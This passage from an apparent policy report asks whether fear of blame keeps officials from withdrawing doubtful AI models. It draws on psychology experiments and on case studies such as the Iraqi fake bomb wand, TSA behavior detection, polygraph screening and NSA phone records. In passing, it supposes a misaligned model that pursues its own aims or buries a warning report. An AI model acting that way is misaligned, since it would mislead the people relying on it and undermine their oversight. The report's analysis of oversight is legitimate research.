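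Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, disputed that reluctance to vaccinate shows a general preference for inaction. According to Jamison and colleagues, critics of these studies object that people may hold fixed beliefs about life and death that rule out some options, and that trading off small probabilities may confuse them. There is less evidence from real decisions. Asch, Baron and colleagues, in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, mailed a survey to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Jamison and colleagues cite this survey as evidence that the laboratory findings extend to parents' actual choices, though subscribers to such a magazine may not be typical parents.

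### When withdrawal counts as an act

Applying these findings to AI models assumes that people see withdrawing a model as acting and keeping it as not acting. In further experiments, Spranca and colleagues identified features that people use to distinguish acting from not acting. Acting usually involves physical movement. When someone lets harm happen, another cause usually stands out, and the harm would have occurred even if the person had been absent or had not known how to prevent it.

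The last feature fits an official who keeps a model, because the model would have kept sorting reports even if she had been on leave. A written warning weakens this defense because she can no longer claim ignorance. The feature about other causes protects her less than one might expect, because it applies to both choices. If the model buries a report warning of an attack, people can blame the model or its developer. If she withdraws the model and analysts miss the report, people can blame the enemy who planned the attack.

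Withdrawal can also happen by omission. Spranca and colleagues class an order not to resuscitate a patient as passive, even though a doctor has to give it. If an authorization expires and nobody renews it, the agency loses the model through inaction, and an official who wants to keep the model has to sign a renewal.

Blame may also depend less on whether someone acted than on whether they did what is normal. Baron and Ritov, in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, reviewed claims that some people show the opposite bias, toward action, and that researchers sometimes mistake a preference for what is normal for omission bias. Withdrawing a model would be strange in a department whose leaders press everyone to adopt AI quickly, but normal in a unit that routinely suspends any tool that fails a test. None of the experiments so far involved taking away a tool that people already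 used, so we can only guess which of these views an inquiry would take.

If withdrawal does count as an act, the evidence is mixed on whether it would earn more credit than inaction when it succeeds. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov found that when the result was the worse one, people always judged an act more harshly than an omission. When the result was the better one, the difference shrank or reversed. Spranca and colleagues asked people to rank the behavior of a mechanic who can switch a runaway train between a track with three workers and a track with two. Ten people ranked switching it toward the two above leaving it on course for the two, and nine ranked it below. An official who withdraws a dangerous model probably can't count on praise, even if everyone learns that she was right.

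### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result was partly luck. According to Spranca and colleagues, Baron and Hershey showed in 1988 that people rated identical decisions as well or poorly made depending on their consequences, even though they knew everything the decision-maker had known at the time.

Baron and Hershey had placed the good and bad results far apart in the questionnaire. Spranca and colleagues put them next to each other by giving the tennis and witness stories additional endings in which the scheme fails. Only 9 of the 57 students then judged the behavior as worse when it succeeded in doing harm, and one judged it as worse when it failed. Most people evidently do not defend judging behavior by its results when they can see that they would be doing so. People conducting an inquiry lack this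 side-by-side comparison because they study only the outcome that occurred.

Outcome bias hurts whoever made the decision before a visible disaster, whether they kept the model or withdrew it. But it can favor keeping the model if failures are common anyway. Suppose that 10% of missions fail with the model and 15% without it. Withdrawal adds 5 percentage points of risk, but people who judge by results may blame it for all the failures that follow, three times as many as it causes. If they don't blame the model for ordinary failures while it is in use, the threshold of an official who cares only about blame also triples, from 25% to 75% in the example with equal traceability and equal penalties. This misjudgment is easy to make because nobody can show that a particular failed mission would have failed anyway.

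### Before and after the first visible failure

Many experiments on regret present a single decision with no history. Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) added an earlier result in four experiments, reported in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*. People attributed more regret to action than to inaction when the earlier result was good or the story mentioned none, but more to inaction when the earlier result was bad. Zeelenberg and colleagues reasoned that a bad result prompts people to act, which makes doing nothing seem abnormal.

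For an AI model, this predicts that blame will shift suddenly at the first visible failure. An official who withdraws a tool that seems to work is doing something unusual, which she will find hard to explain if a mission fails. Once the tool has visibly failed, she will instead find it hard to explain why she left it in use. If the 1.8 to 1 ratio of penalties simply reversed at that moment, the withdrawal threshold of an official who cares only about blame would fall from 44% to 14%, and the likelihood ratio she needs would fall from about 79 to about 16. Nobody has measured such a reversal for AI models, but the direction is plausible. A public failure would also push her toward withdrawal in two other ways, because it is evidence of danger and makes later harm easier to trace to her.

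The reversal could also lead an agency to overcorrect and drop a sound model after a single embarrassing error. A failed laboratory test that few people hear about may not change anyone's sense of what is normal, so the agency could keep a dangerous model until it fails in the field, and that first failure may be catastrophic. If the bad result people remember is a mission that failed while the model was switched off, the normal response is to switch it back on and leave it running.

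Regret and blame can also differ. In the experiment by Jamison and colleagues, participants blamed John and the witness more for acting but attributed more regret to them for not acting, by 0.19 to 0.26 standard deviations. Zeelenberg and colleagues' result might therefore be a better guide to how the official will feel after a second failure than to how an inquiry will treat her.

### What managers report about their own decisions

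Artinger and colleagues' survey of 950 public managers in one large German administration is useful because it asked about real decisions. Four in five managers said that at least one of their ten most important decisions of the past year had been defensive, and 17% said that at least half had been. Superiors passed the invitation down the hierarchy level by level, so managers who feared embarrassing answers could stop it, which probably made the figures too low.

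Artinger and colleagues also asked for examples, some of which involve keeping something that works badly. One manager kept a senior colleague on the team despite expecting severe harm to its work, because removing him would have meant a conflict. Services had stalled for 16 months. Another stayed with an outside IT provider whose service was very poor, and admitted that the team should have made the effort to find a replacement. The IT case resembles an agency's dependence on an AI model, but the motive was to avoid the effort of changing provider. An outsider who saw only that the office had kept a bad service could easily have attributed the decision to fear of blame.

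Of all the examples, 35% involved avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates and 19% involved giving in to pressure from superiors. Few managers mentioned legal consequences. If security agencies are similar, the official may worry less about a future inquiry than about the next meeting with the commander who wants the model. Complaints after a withdrawal would then matter even if no mission failed.

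Managers reported fewer defensive decisions in teams that responded to errors by looking for causes instead of culprits, with a correlation of −0.31. This correlation doesn't establish causation, and people who decide defensively may also describe their teams more negatively. Together, the measured factors explained about 13% of the variation between managers. Political influence made no detectable difference, although managers often mentioned politics when asked why people decide defensively. Artinger and colleagues suspect that some of them used politics as a scapegoat.

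Fear of blame can also lead doctors to act. Artinger and colleagues cite a survey in which 93% of American doctors reported defensive practices, such as ordering scans that patients did not need. If a doctor skips a scan and misses a tumor, an identifiable patient can sue, while the cost of unnecessary scans is spread over everyone. An official deciding whether to test an AI model may instead have an incentive not to test it.

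### Whether voters reward prevention

Withdrawing a dangerous model may earn little credit because the harm it prevents never happens. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for this pattern in American elections by comparing federal disaster spending in each county with the vote for the president's party in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Increasing relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote, although each dollar prevented an estimated $15 of later damage. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

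Two details weaken this finding as support for the premise about delayed and invisible harm. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no votes either, which counts against the idea that voters credit the wrong administration. Voters also rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and gave no detectable reward for relief that benefited a whole community, such as clearing debris. Some of the pattern may therefore reflect a preference for direct payments more than a failure to notice prevention. An official who decides about an AI model has no such payments to offer, whatever the decision.

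Healy and Malhotra also note that the government invested heavily in airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. This form of prevention was highly visible and followed a disaster that everyone remembered. This fits the prediction that a model's first public failure would make caution easier to defend.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters don't value prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% would do the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had or had not raised spending on prevention or relief, at the cost of higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Raising spending on prevention improved a governor's prospects 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief. In actual elections from 1990 to 2022, voters also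 approved 82% of the disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures put on the ballot, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on the ballot over a similar period.

The two findings are compatible if voters value prevention but seldom notice it. Survey respondents were told what each governor had done, whereas voters in real elections hear about disaster relief in the news but not about reinforced levees. If so, people would support an official who withdrew a dangerous model if they knew what she had prevented. When the official works at a security agency, they usually wouldn't know, because the model's faults and the missions it served may both be secret.

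Gilens and colleagues also cite research finding that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. An official might likewise keep a doubtful AI model to avoid criticism that few people would make.

### Blame for following or overruling an algorithm

Legal scholars have worried that officials will follow algorithms to protect themselves from blame. If a defendant commits a crime after release, critics can fault the judge for ignoring an algorithm that rated him as dangerous, but a judge who followed a mistaken algorithm can cite it in her defense. Some behavior fits this account. In Kentucky, a lenient recommendation from a bail algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases, perhaps because judges expected to receive less of the blame if they followed the recommendation.

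Researchers tested whether the public blames officials this way. In 2021, they gave nearly 2,800 American adults a story about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decided alone. In others, the judge had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either followed or rejected it. Respondents blamed a judge who followed the algorithm about 9% more than one who decided alone, and a judge who rejected it about 6% more. Both increases were small, and blame did not vary significantly with the source of the advice. In another sample of about 1,400 people in 2022, the effects were even smaller and no longer statistically significant.

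Respondents blamed the algorithm when it had given bad advice, but they did not blame the judge any less. This counts against the premise that each party is blamed less when responsibility is shared. Some respondents thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had given up a duty to think for herself, which seems to have made them blame her more. Critics could make the same complaint about an official who let a doubtful model go on sorting reports.

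In other, less reassuring experiments, participants read stories about courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare. They held a biased human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed to the decision, and advice from a person reduced responsibility about as much. The results may differ because these stories concerned biased decisions instead of a fatal mistake, or because small changes in wording strongly affect the results of such studies. Together, the experiments suggest that an algorithm reduces the blame on an official at most as much as a human adviser would.

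Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that whether an AI system could be explained had no effect on how much people blamed its developers and users. This suggests that people may not excuse an official for misjudging a model just because nobody understands how it works. Considerations of harm and unfairness increased blame, which is some evidence against perfectly flat penalties, though people who are blamed more do not necessarily lose more.

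All of these participants were members of the public, whereas an official in a security agency answers mainly to superiors, inspectors and legislators, who may judge differently. In the 2022 sample, when the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, respondents with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least. If the people reviewing a withdrawal are specialists who helped to build or buy the model, they may judge the official more harshly than the average respondent would. Testers who had warned the official about the model would probably be more lenient.

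## Security tools kept or dropped after doubts about their worth

Security agencies had to decide what to do about tools of doubtful value long before language models existed. In four well-documented cases, officials had evidence that a tool did not work or added little: a fake bomb detector in Iraq, a program for spotting suspicious airline passengers, lie-detector tests for workers in the US nuclear complex, and a database of Americans' phone calls.

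None of these tools could pursue aims of its own, as a misaligned model might. They did harm by missing threats, casting suspicion on innocent people or intruding on privacy. They are still a good test of the blame argument, because a tool that does nothing should be easy to give up. For such a tool, the added chance of mission failure after withdrawal (q in the threshold formula) is close to zero, so even weak evidence of harm should be enough to justify withdrawal. If an agency keeps the tool, real mission need cannot be the reason. The reason might be fear of blame, but it might also be bribes, a sincere belief that the tool works, its value as a deterrent, reluctance to write off money already spent, or the lack of a substitute.

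### A fake bomb detector in Baghdad

The ADE 651 was a handheld wand with a telescopic antenna on a swivel. James McCormick, a British businessman, sold it as a bomb detector, but it could not detect anything. *The Bomb Detectors That Didn't Work in Baghdad* (Boghani, 2016) reports that he modeled it on a novelty golf ball finder. The antenna swung freely, so a slight tilt of the hand could make it point at a car, which may be why some guards trusted it. Iraq spent at least $85 million on the wands and put one at nearly every checkpoint in the country, according to Rudaw's *Abadi orders security to stop using 'magic wands' to detect explosives*.

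When Iraqi forces first began using the wands, American and British commanders in the country called them useless and advised the government to stop, according to The New Arab's *Iraq's bogus bomb detectors finally banned after Baghdad blasts*. In 2010 the prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, ordered an investigation, but it was inconclusive and the forces kept using the device, as Boing Boing (2016) recounted. The wands stayed in regular use even after a British court sentenced McCormick to ten years in prison in 2013. British police said at the time that he had earned more than $40 million from sales to Iraq alone, according to The Express Tribune.

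On 3 July 2016 a suicide bomber killed at least 292 people in Karrada, a shopping district of Baghdad. The bomber's minibus had come about 50 kilometers from Diyala province and would have passed through at least half a dozen checkpoints, most of which probably used the wand. Within about a day, Maliki's successor, Haider al-Abadi, ordered the security forces to stop using it. This was six years after the inconclusive investigation and three years after the seller went to prison. Stopping its use took only an order from the prime minister, which either man could have given earlier.

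Corruption is the obvious rival explanation, and it accounts well for the purchase. An Iraqi court jailed the head of the Interior Ministry's bomb squad for taking bribes from McCormick. An official who has taken a bribe will defend the product whether or not anyone would blame him for a bombing. But he was in prison well before 2016, so his bribes cannot explain the last few years of the product's use unless other people were still protecting the deal. Abadi apparently suspected this, since he also ordered a new inquiry into corrupt purchases.

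Sincere belief can explain a checkpoint guard's behavior better than that of a minister who had read about the trial. Yet the interior minister, Mohammed Ghabban, who resigned after the bombing, had just promised to set up a committee to find out whether the devices worked. He said that he had inherited the problem and that it was "bigger than the Ministry of Interior", according to DW's *Iraqi interior minister quits*. After a criminal conviction for fraud, a committee could have added little to what was known about the wand, but it could have spread responsibility for the answer, which an official who fears blame might want.

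The lack of a substitute also mattered, though the wand did nothing. Without a wand, a guard had to spend time searching cars by hand or let them through. The Independent reported that Abadi paired his ban with an order for X-ray systems at the entrances to Baghdad and other provinces. The checkpoints were critical to the mission, and an official could easily assume that the wand was too.

Suppose an official had withdrawn the wands in 2014. Baghdad suffered frequent bombings, so one would almost certainly have followed within months, and critics could have asked why the guards at the last checkpoint had no device. Her order would not have made the bombing more likely, but people who judge decisions by their results could still have blamed her for it. If a bombing was nearly certain and an inquiry had an 80% chance of tracing it to her order, the figure used in the earlier examples, she faced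 roughly an 80% chance of blame for a harmless decision, whereas keeping the wands in use let her leave the blame with the bombers.

This fits the long delay, and the sudden ban fits the prediction that blame reverses after a visible failure. After the Karrada bombing, many Iraqis blamed Abadi's government for failing to protect them, according to Rudaw. But bombs had passed checkpoints before, and years of smaller attacks had not led to a ban. The ban came only after an exceptionally large attack, when the fraud was already public knowledge. Blame may therefore reverse much later than experiments with a single earlier failure would suggest.

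### Two screening programs with weak tests

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, began deploying a behavior-detection program called SPOT in fiscal year 2007. Officers watched people in airport lines for signs of stress, fear or deception and sent some of them for extra screening. In May 2010, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, objected that the TSA had deployed SPOT without first validating it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years and found that people who tried to spot deception from behavior performed at or slightly above chance. By then the TSA had spent about $900 million on the program, according to GAO.

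A test slightly better than chance provides very little evidence. If an officer correctly judges 54% of liars and 54% of honest passengers, a judgment that someone is lying has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If one in a million passengers is a terrorist, such a judgment raises the chance that the passenger is a terrorist to about 1.2 in a million.

In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent, reported in its own study that SPOT officers picked out high-risk travelers much more often than random selection would. GAO said that weaknesses in the study's methods limited its usefulness. It also found that referral rates varied, which raised questions about how officers were using the behavioral signs. GAO recommended that the TSA limit spending on the program until it had scientifically valid evidence. The Department of Homeland Security (2013) rejected that recommendation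 in a letter of 17 September responding to a draft of GAO's report.

The head of the TSA could have ended the program and Congress could have stopped funding it, but neither did so in 2013. In 2016 and 2017, the TSA moved its specialist officers into the ordinary screening workforce, where some still used behavior detection. No attack or scandal prompted the change, which came six or seven years after GAO's first objection. It was closer to restriction than to withdrawal, as this report uses those terms.

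Fear of blame could explain the TSA's resistance. If an official had abolished the program and an airliner had then been attacked, few people would have accepted an auditor's report as a defense. The department's stated position, that the program worked, explains the resistance equally well. Private admissions that SPOT was useless, made while officials defended it in public, would favor the first explanation, but GAO reported none. The order of events suggests fear of blame more strongly, because the TSA finished its first validation study about four years after it began deployment. One would expect that delay from officials who had little to gain from a bad result, but officials in a hurry to close gaps in airport security might also have deployed the program first.

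The money already spent and the jobs of the officers it paid may also have mattered, but officials were unlikely to give either as a reason. The lack of a substitute is easier to defend. Scanners detect weapons, and the TSA had no other tool at the checkpoint for judging a passenger's intentions.

The US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, faced a similar choice over the polygraph. The device records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. The department used it to screen employees for espionage and sabotage, without a specific incident to investigate. Congress had pressed for such tests after fears of Chinese spying at the laboratories in the late 1990s.

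The National Research Council's review of the science, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), included an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. An agency could set the test to catch most spies or to avoid flagging most loyal employees. The first two rows below are the council's figures, and the others are calculated from them.

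| | Set to catch most spies | Set to spare loyal employees |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail it | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Likelihood ratio of a failed test | 5 | 51 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

Before the test, each employee has a 0.1% chance of being a spy. On the stricter setting, which flags few loyal employees, passing lowers that only to 0.08%, so the agency learns almost nothing from a pass. On the sensitive setting, investigators must sort through 200 loyal employees for each spy flagged. The council called this an "unacceptable choice" and judged the test too inaccurate to rely on for screening. Spies could also learn to control their responses, and they had the most reason to do so.

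Senators Jeff Bingaman and Pete Domenici called on the Department of Energy to abolish its polygraph tests, Shankar Vedantam reported in *Can Polygraphs Detect Spies?* in The Washington Post. They had sponsored legislation requiring the department to write a new polygraph rule based on the National Research Council's findings. In April 2003 the department nevertheless proposed to keep its program essentially unchanged. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, from the Congressional Research Service, reports that the department eventually cut the number of employees covered from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007.

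That took three or four years and was not a full withdrawal, but it removed most of the harm to loyal employees. At the council's rates for the sensitive setting, testing 20,000 people would falsely flag about 3,200 of them, and testing 2,250 would falsely flag about 360. If spies seek out the most secret jobs, the remaining tests also cover the people most worth testing.

Officials had better reasons to keep the polygraph than to keep the wand. The National Research Council accepted that polygraph screening probably deters some spies and leads some employees to admit violations. It found no technique that outperformed the polygraph and none likely to replace it soon. An official with no fear of blame might therefore have kept a smaller program. But the council pointed out that the test deters people only if they believe in it. An agency that studies the test's accuracy and publishes the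 results may weaken that belief, so managers who want to preserve the deterrent have a reason to avoid finding out how well the test detects spies. The council also warned that managers may come to believe in the test themselves and relax other precautions.

The polygraph also had well-organized opponents. Bingaman and Domenici both represented New Mexico, home to two of the weapons laboratories, and the employees under suspicion were scientists who could argue about error rates. These opponents probably had the effect Leaver's model predicts when a second informed group complains about the opposite mistake. The airline passengers whom officers pulled aside had no comparable group to object for them, and the people a missed car bomb would harm could not complain beforehand.

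### The phone records that the NSA stopped collecting

The strongest evidence against the blame argument is that the National Security Agency chose to stop using a counterterrorism tool in 2019. The program began in late 2001, soon after the September 11 attacks. The agency collected records of nearly all calls handled by certain American phone companies, including the numbers, dates and durations but not what people said. David Medine, chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, explained in *Statement of David Medine* (2014) that analysts could search the database only for a number that a designated official had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. A search could return that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, three steps would reach a million numbers.

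People inside the agency doubted the program years before the public knew of it. Dilanian (2015) of the Associated Press reported that a proposal to end it was circulating among top managers in early 2013. The proposal's supporters argued that costs were rising, that the system missed most mobile calls and that it was not central to uncovering terrorist plots. They also feared public outrage if the program became public. In an earlier article, Dilanian traced such objections to 2009, when a senior codebreaker told the director, Keith Alexander, that storing Americans' records changed the character of the agency. Alexander asked technical staff to examine whether phone companies could hold the records instead. After consulting the White House and key lawmakers, the government kept the program as it was.

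These critics complicate the premise that harm from keeping a tool is hard to trace. One of their arguments for stopping was that they expected a scandal that would be traced directly to the agency. Fear of blame therefore pushed some officials toward withdrawal, but it did not persuade those who could order it.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, leaked the program's existence to the press. The agency's leaders defended the program forcefully and did not mention the internal debate, though the leak might have given the director a chance to act on the 2013 proposal, which had not yet reached him. Two former senior officials doubted that Alexander would have approved the proposal, because he thought the records were still valuable to the FBI. According to Dilanian, Medine said that the agency gave the oversight board "a pretty strong defense", but that its success stories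 "didn't pan out".

The board examined each of the 12 terrorism cases in which the government said the phone records had helped. In seven, the records added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots, but the FBI had obtained the same information by other means in nearly all of those. In five, they helped to show that a known suspect or plot had no American contacts. In one case they helped to identify an unknown suspect, a man who had sent money to a foreign terrorist group, though the FBI might have found him anyway. In the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, the program's one concrete result was an unknown phone number belonging to a conspirator already known to the FBI.

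The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no case in which the NSA's bulk phone records program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In January 2014 it recommended ending the program, arguing that it was unlawful, intruded seriously on privacy and added little. David Medine, the board's chairman, cited the 9/11 Commission's principle that the executive bears the burden of proving that a power "actually materially enhances security". Under that principle, an agency must justify keeping a tool, so the officials who wanted to drop this one would have had much less to prove.

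Board member Rachel Brand dissented from the recommendation to shut the program down without an adequate alternative. She had "no doubt" that after another large attack the public would turn on the intelligence agencies for failing to prevent it. Her prediction resembles the argument about unequal blame, but she used it to warn against swings in policy after each crisis and did not say that anyone had kept the program to protect a career. She also thought the board had given too little weight to preventing attacks, which is a judgment about the mission.

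Keeping the program had always required officials to act. From 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had to renew it about every 90 days, and the government requested and received nearly 30 renewals before the leak. The renewals recorded the names of the people involved but did not lead to withdrawal, probably because the judges were ruling on whether the collection was lawful and heard only the government's lawyers. Requiring renewal will do little to expose a tool's faults unless the reviewer asks whether the tool works.

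Congress ended the bulk collection with a law passed in June 2015. Under the narrower system that replaced it, phone companies kept the records and the agency requested those within two steps of an approved number. According to FCW, the agency still collected more than 434 million call records in 2018, some of them duplicates, by targeting only 11 people. Some companies also supplied records the agency had no right to receive, and one bad record at the first step could bring in many more at the second. In 2018 the agency began deleting all the records it had collected under the new law, and in early 2019 it stopped using the system.

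The oversight board's second review, published in February 2020, put the cost of the narrower program at about $100 million over four years. The agency had written 15 intelligence reports using the program. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one of those led to an investigation.

Low value is clearly part of the explanation, because a small q lowers an official's threshold along with the public's. On that reading, the 2019 decision is consistent with the blame argument but offers little evidence about what happens when an agency would badly miss a tool. Low value cannot explain the timing, however, because the agency had kept the program each time it looked weak, to internal critics in 2009 and 2013 and to the board in 2014.

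By 2019 three other things had changed. Because of faulty records, the agency was collecting information illegally, so keeping the program exposed officials to a specific and traceable charge. The board had publicly concluded in its first report that the earlier, larger program had made no concrete difference, which would have helped anyone defending a withdrawal. The phone companies also still held their records, and the FBI could obtain a suspect's with a court order, so the agency was giving up only a convenience. In the formula's terms, a_k, the traceability of harm from keeping a tool, had gone up, while a_w and q had gone down. This one decision doesn't show which change mattered most.

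The Trump administration asked Congress to renew the legal authority permanently, FCW reported, although the agency had suspended the tool that relied on it. The request protected the agency in case the suspension was a mistake, because officials could have said after an attack that they had asked to keep the option open. They may simply have wanted the system back once engineers had fixed it. The withdrawal became complete only when Congress let the authority expire on 15 March 2020.

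### What triggered each change, and how long it took

Governments took from under a year to about four years to act after the clearest public evidence appeared, and the trigger was different each time.

| Tool | Clearest public evidence | Change | Delay | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE 651 | Seller's conviction, 2013 | Ban, July 2016 | 3 years | A bombing that killed at least 292 people |
| Behavior detection | GAO report, 2013 | Specialist officers merged into ordinary screening, 2016–2017 | 3 to 4 years | Reorganization after repeated audits |
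| Polygraph screening | National Research Council report, 2003 | About nine in ten employees exempted, 2006–2007 | 3 to 4 years | A law requiring a new rule |
| Bulk phone records | Oversight board's report, January 2014 | Replacement by a narrower program, June 2015 | 17 months | A leak and the approaching expiry of the law |
| Narrower phone-records program | Deletion of faulty records, 2018 | Suspension, early 2019 | Under a year | Legal breaches, cost and low value |

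The starting dates make the agencies look quicker to act than they were, because private warnings often came earlier. The bulk phone-records program lasted about six years after the first known internal objections. Allied commanders had warned Iraq about the wands before Maliki's 2010 investigation.

In all five rows, evidence of poor performance was not enough to get a tool withdrawn without something else, such as a disaster, a new law or a breach of an old one. This is consistent with officials needing someone else to share or take responsibility for withdrawal. It could also happen in any large organization, since changing rules and retraining staff take time even when nobody fears blame.

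Fear of blame should make officials most reluctant to drop a useless tool where failures are common, because they are at risk only if a failure follows that people can connect with their decision. Bombings were common in Baghdad, and the government kept a worthless bomb-detection wand until a catastrophic attack made keeping it harder to defend. Large terrorist attacks are rare in the United States, and the NSA suspended its phone-records program without an attack forcing it to. The TSA fits this pattern poorly, because attacks on American airliners were also very rare, yet the agency resisted its auditors for years. Perhaps officials worried greatly about the blame a single attack would bring, or perhaps they believed in the program.

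The rival explanations fit some cases better than others. Bribery explains much of the wand's history but nothing documented in the American cases. Deterrence and the lack of a better test could justify keeping a smaller polygraph program. Sincere belief is hard to rule out for the TSA and well supported for the NSA, where Alexander defended the phone records program in private as well as in public. The effect of sunk costs is hard to test because a large budget also means more staff and suppliers who want to keep the tool. At the NSA, rising future costs gave critics a reason to end the program.

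None of these officials is known to have admitted keeping a tool for fear of blame, so the evidence for that motive is indirect. It is strongest for the wand after 2013, when there was no longer a credible case that it worked and the best-known bribe-taker was already in prison. Even then, other corrupt officials may have been protecting it.

### Tools that agencies drop quietly

All four cases became public because of an audit, a scientific review, a leak or a disaster. When an agency tries a tool, finds it useless and drops it within a month, outsiders rarely hear about it. A collection of famous cases will therefore make agencies look more reluctant to drop tools than they are.

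Publicly known cases could greatly overstate how often agencies keep useless tools. Suppose agencies discover 200 useless tools, drop 180 promptly and keep 20. If outsiders learn of 5% of the dropped tools and 80% of the kept ones, they will know of 9 dropped tools and 16 kept ones, so agencies will appear to keep 64% of useless tools when they actually keep 10%. Secrecy can also hide failures to withdraw tools, because some intelligence agencies may still be using worthless ones that no auditor has examined.

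Snowden's leak allows a small check on this problem because it exposed one program that the NSA had kept, which collected phone records, and another that it had already dropped. Until 2011 the agency also collected records of who was emailing whom, including some Americans, but not the contents of the messages. It stopped after weighing the costs against the benefits, according to Dilanian, and the public found out only through the leak. Alexander saw little value in the email records but, former officials said, still saw crucial value in the phone records. Both programs were secret, and a terrorist attack could have embarrassed whoever ended either one. Alexander's differing views of their usefulness explain their different fates more simply than a difference in expected blame does.

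## Drug regulation, where blame often favors caution

Critics usually accuse drug regulators of being too cautious, whereas the blame argument predicts that officials will not be cautious enough about AI models already in use. Officials in both fields may fear blame equally, so comparing them can show why that fear favors one choice over another. Economists and political scientists have studied the question for fifty years, mostly at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States.

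### Harmful drugs allowed and useful drugs withheld

A drug regulator can err by allowing a harmful or useless product or by keeping a useful one from patients. Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, argued in *Drug Kingpin*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that both mistakes harm the public but have very different consequences for the regulator. Allowing a harmful drug exposes officials to attacks from the media and patient groups and to congressional investigations.

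*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, a web page by critics of the agency, illustrates the difference in blame with an imaginary boy called Tommy. If a new drug's side effects kill him, reporters interview his parents, and people blame the officials who approved it. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctors probably never learn that it would have saved him. The critics add that a bad approval tends to get corrected because patients fall ill and complain, while a bad refusal produces no such signal.

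The same page quotes Miller's account of leading the team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, saying, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." This is a rare first-hand report of the motive, and no official in the security cases is known to have admitted to it. But the account concerns only one supervisor, and Miller was an opponent of the agency when he published it in 2000.

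### How cautious the FDA has been

In 1962 Congress began requiring proof that a new drug works before the FDA could approve it. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), the economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that this change halved the number of new drugs each year without making ineffective ones any less common. He estimated the net cost at $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

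Even if Peltzman's figures are right, they measure the effect of a law and the way the FDA enforced it. A reviewer who didn't fear blame would still have had to reject drugs that lacked the required proof. A staff shortage also caused some of the delay. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews got 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added.

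People also blame the FDA for being slow. When Senator Edward Kennedy opened hearings on the agency in August 1974, he said that some critics accused it of denying Americans treatments that were available much earlier abroad, and others accused it of letting unsafe and ineffective drugs onto the market (U.S. Senate, *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74*, 1974). In *Reputation and Power*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter traces most of the agency's power to its reputation for competence and vigilance, which also limits what it can do. An agency that depends so heavily on its reputation has reason to fear both complaints.

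Deadlines make it easier to blame someone for a delay because they set the date after which a decision is late. Carpenter explained in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that investors, financial analysts and patient groups begin to press for a decision as a review deadline approaches. Missing the deadline costs the FDA little money but damages its reputation. He warned that doubling the penalty for lateness could quadruple the resulting error or increase it even more.

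Another way to look for excessive caution is to ask how strict drug trials should be. Companies usually design a trial so that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the chance that would minimize the expected harm to patients from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. It was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer but only 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

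Montazerhodjat and Lo explain the method in an earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015). They scored the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, based on the deaths and disability it causes and how many people have it. They scored the side effects of medical treatment in the same way, at 0.07, and used this as the harm per patient from an ineffective drug. They assumed that a new drug has a 50% chance of working. They also counted harm during the trial, when some patients take an ineffective drug or everyone waits longer for an effective one. The table shows some of their results and the likelihood ratio calculated from them, which measures how strongly a passed trial supports the conclusion that the drug works.

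| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing for a useless drug | Chance of passing for a drug that works | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 98.8% | 3.5 |
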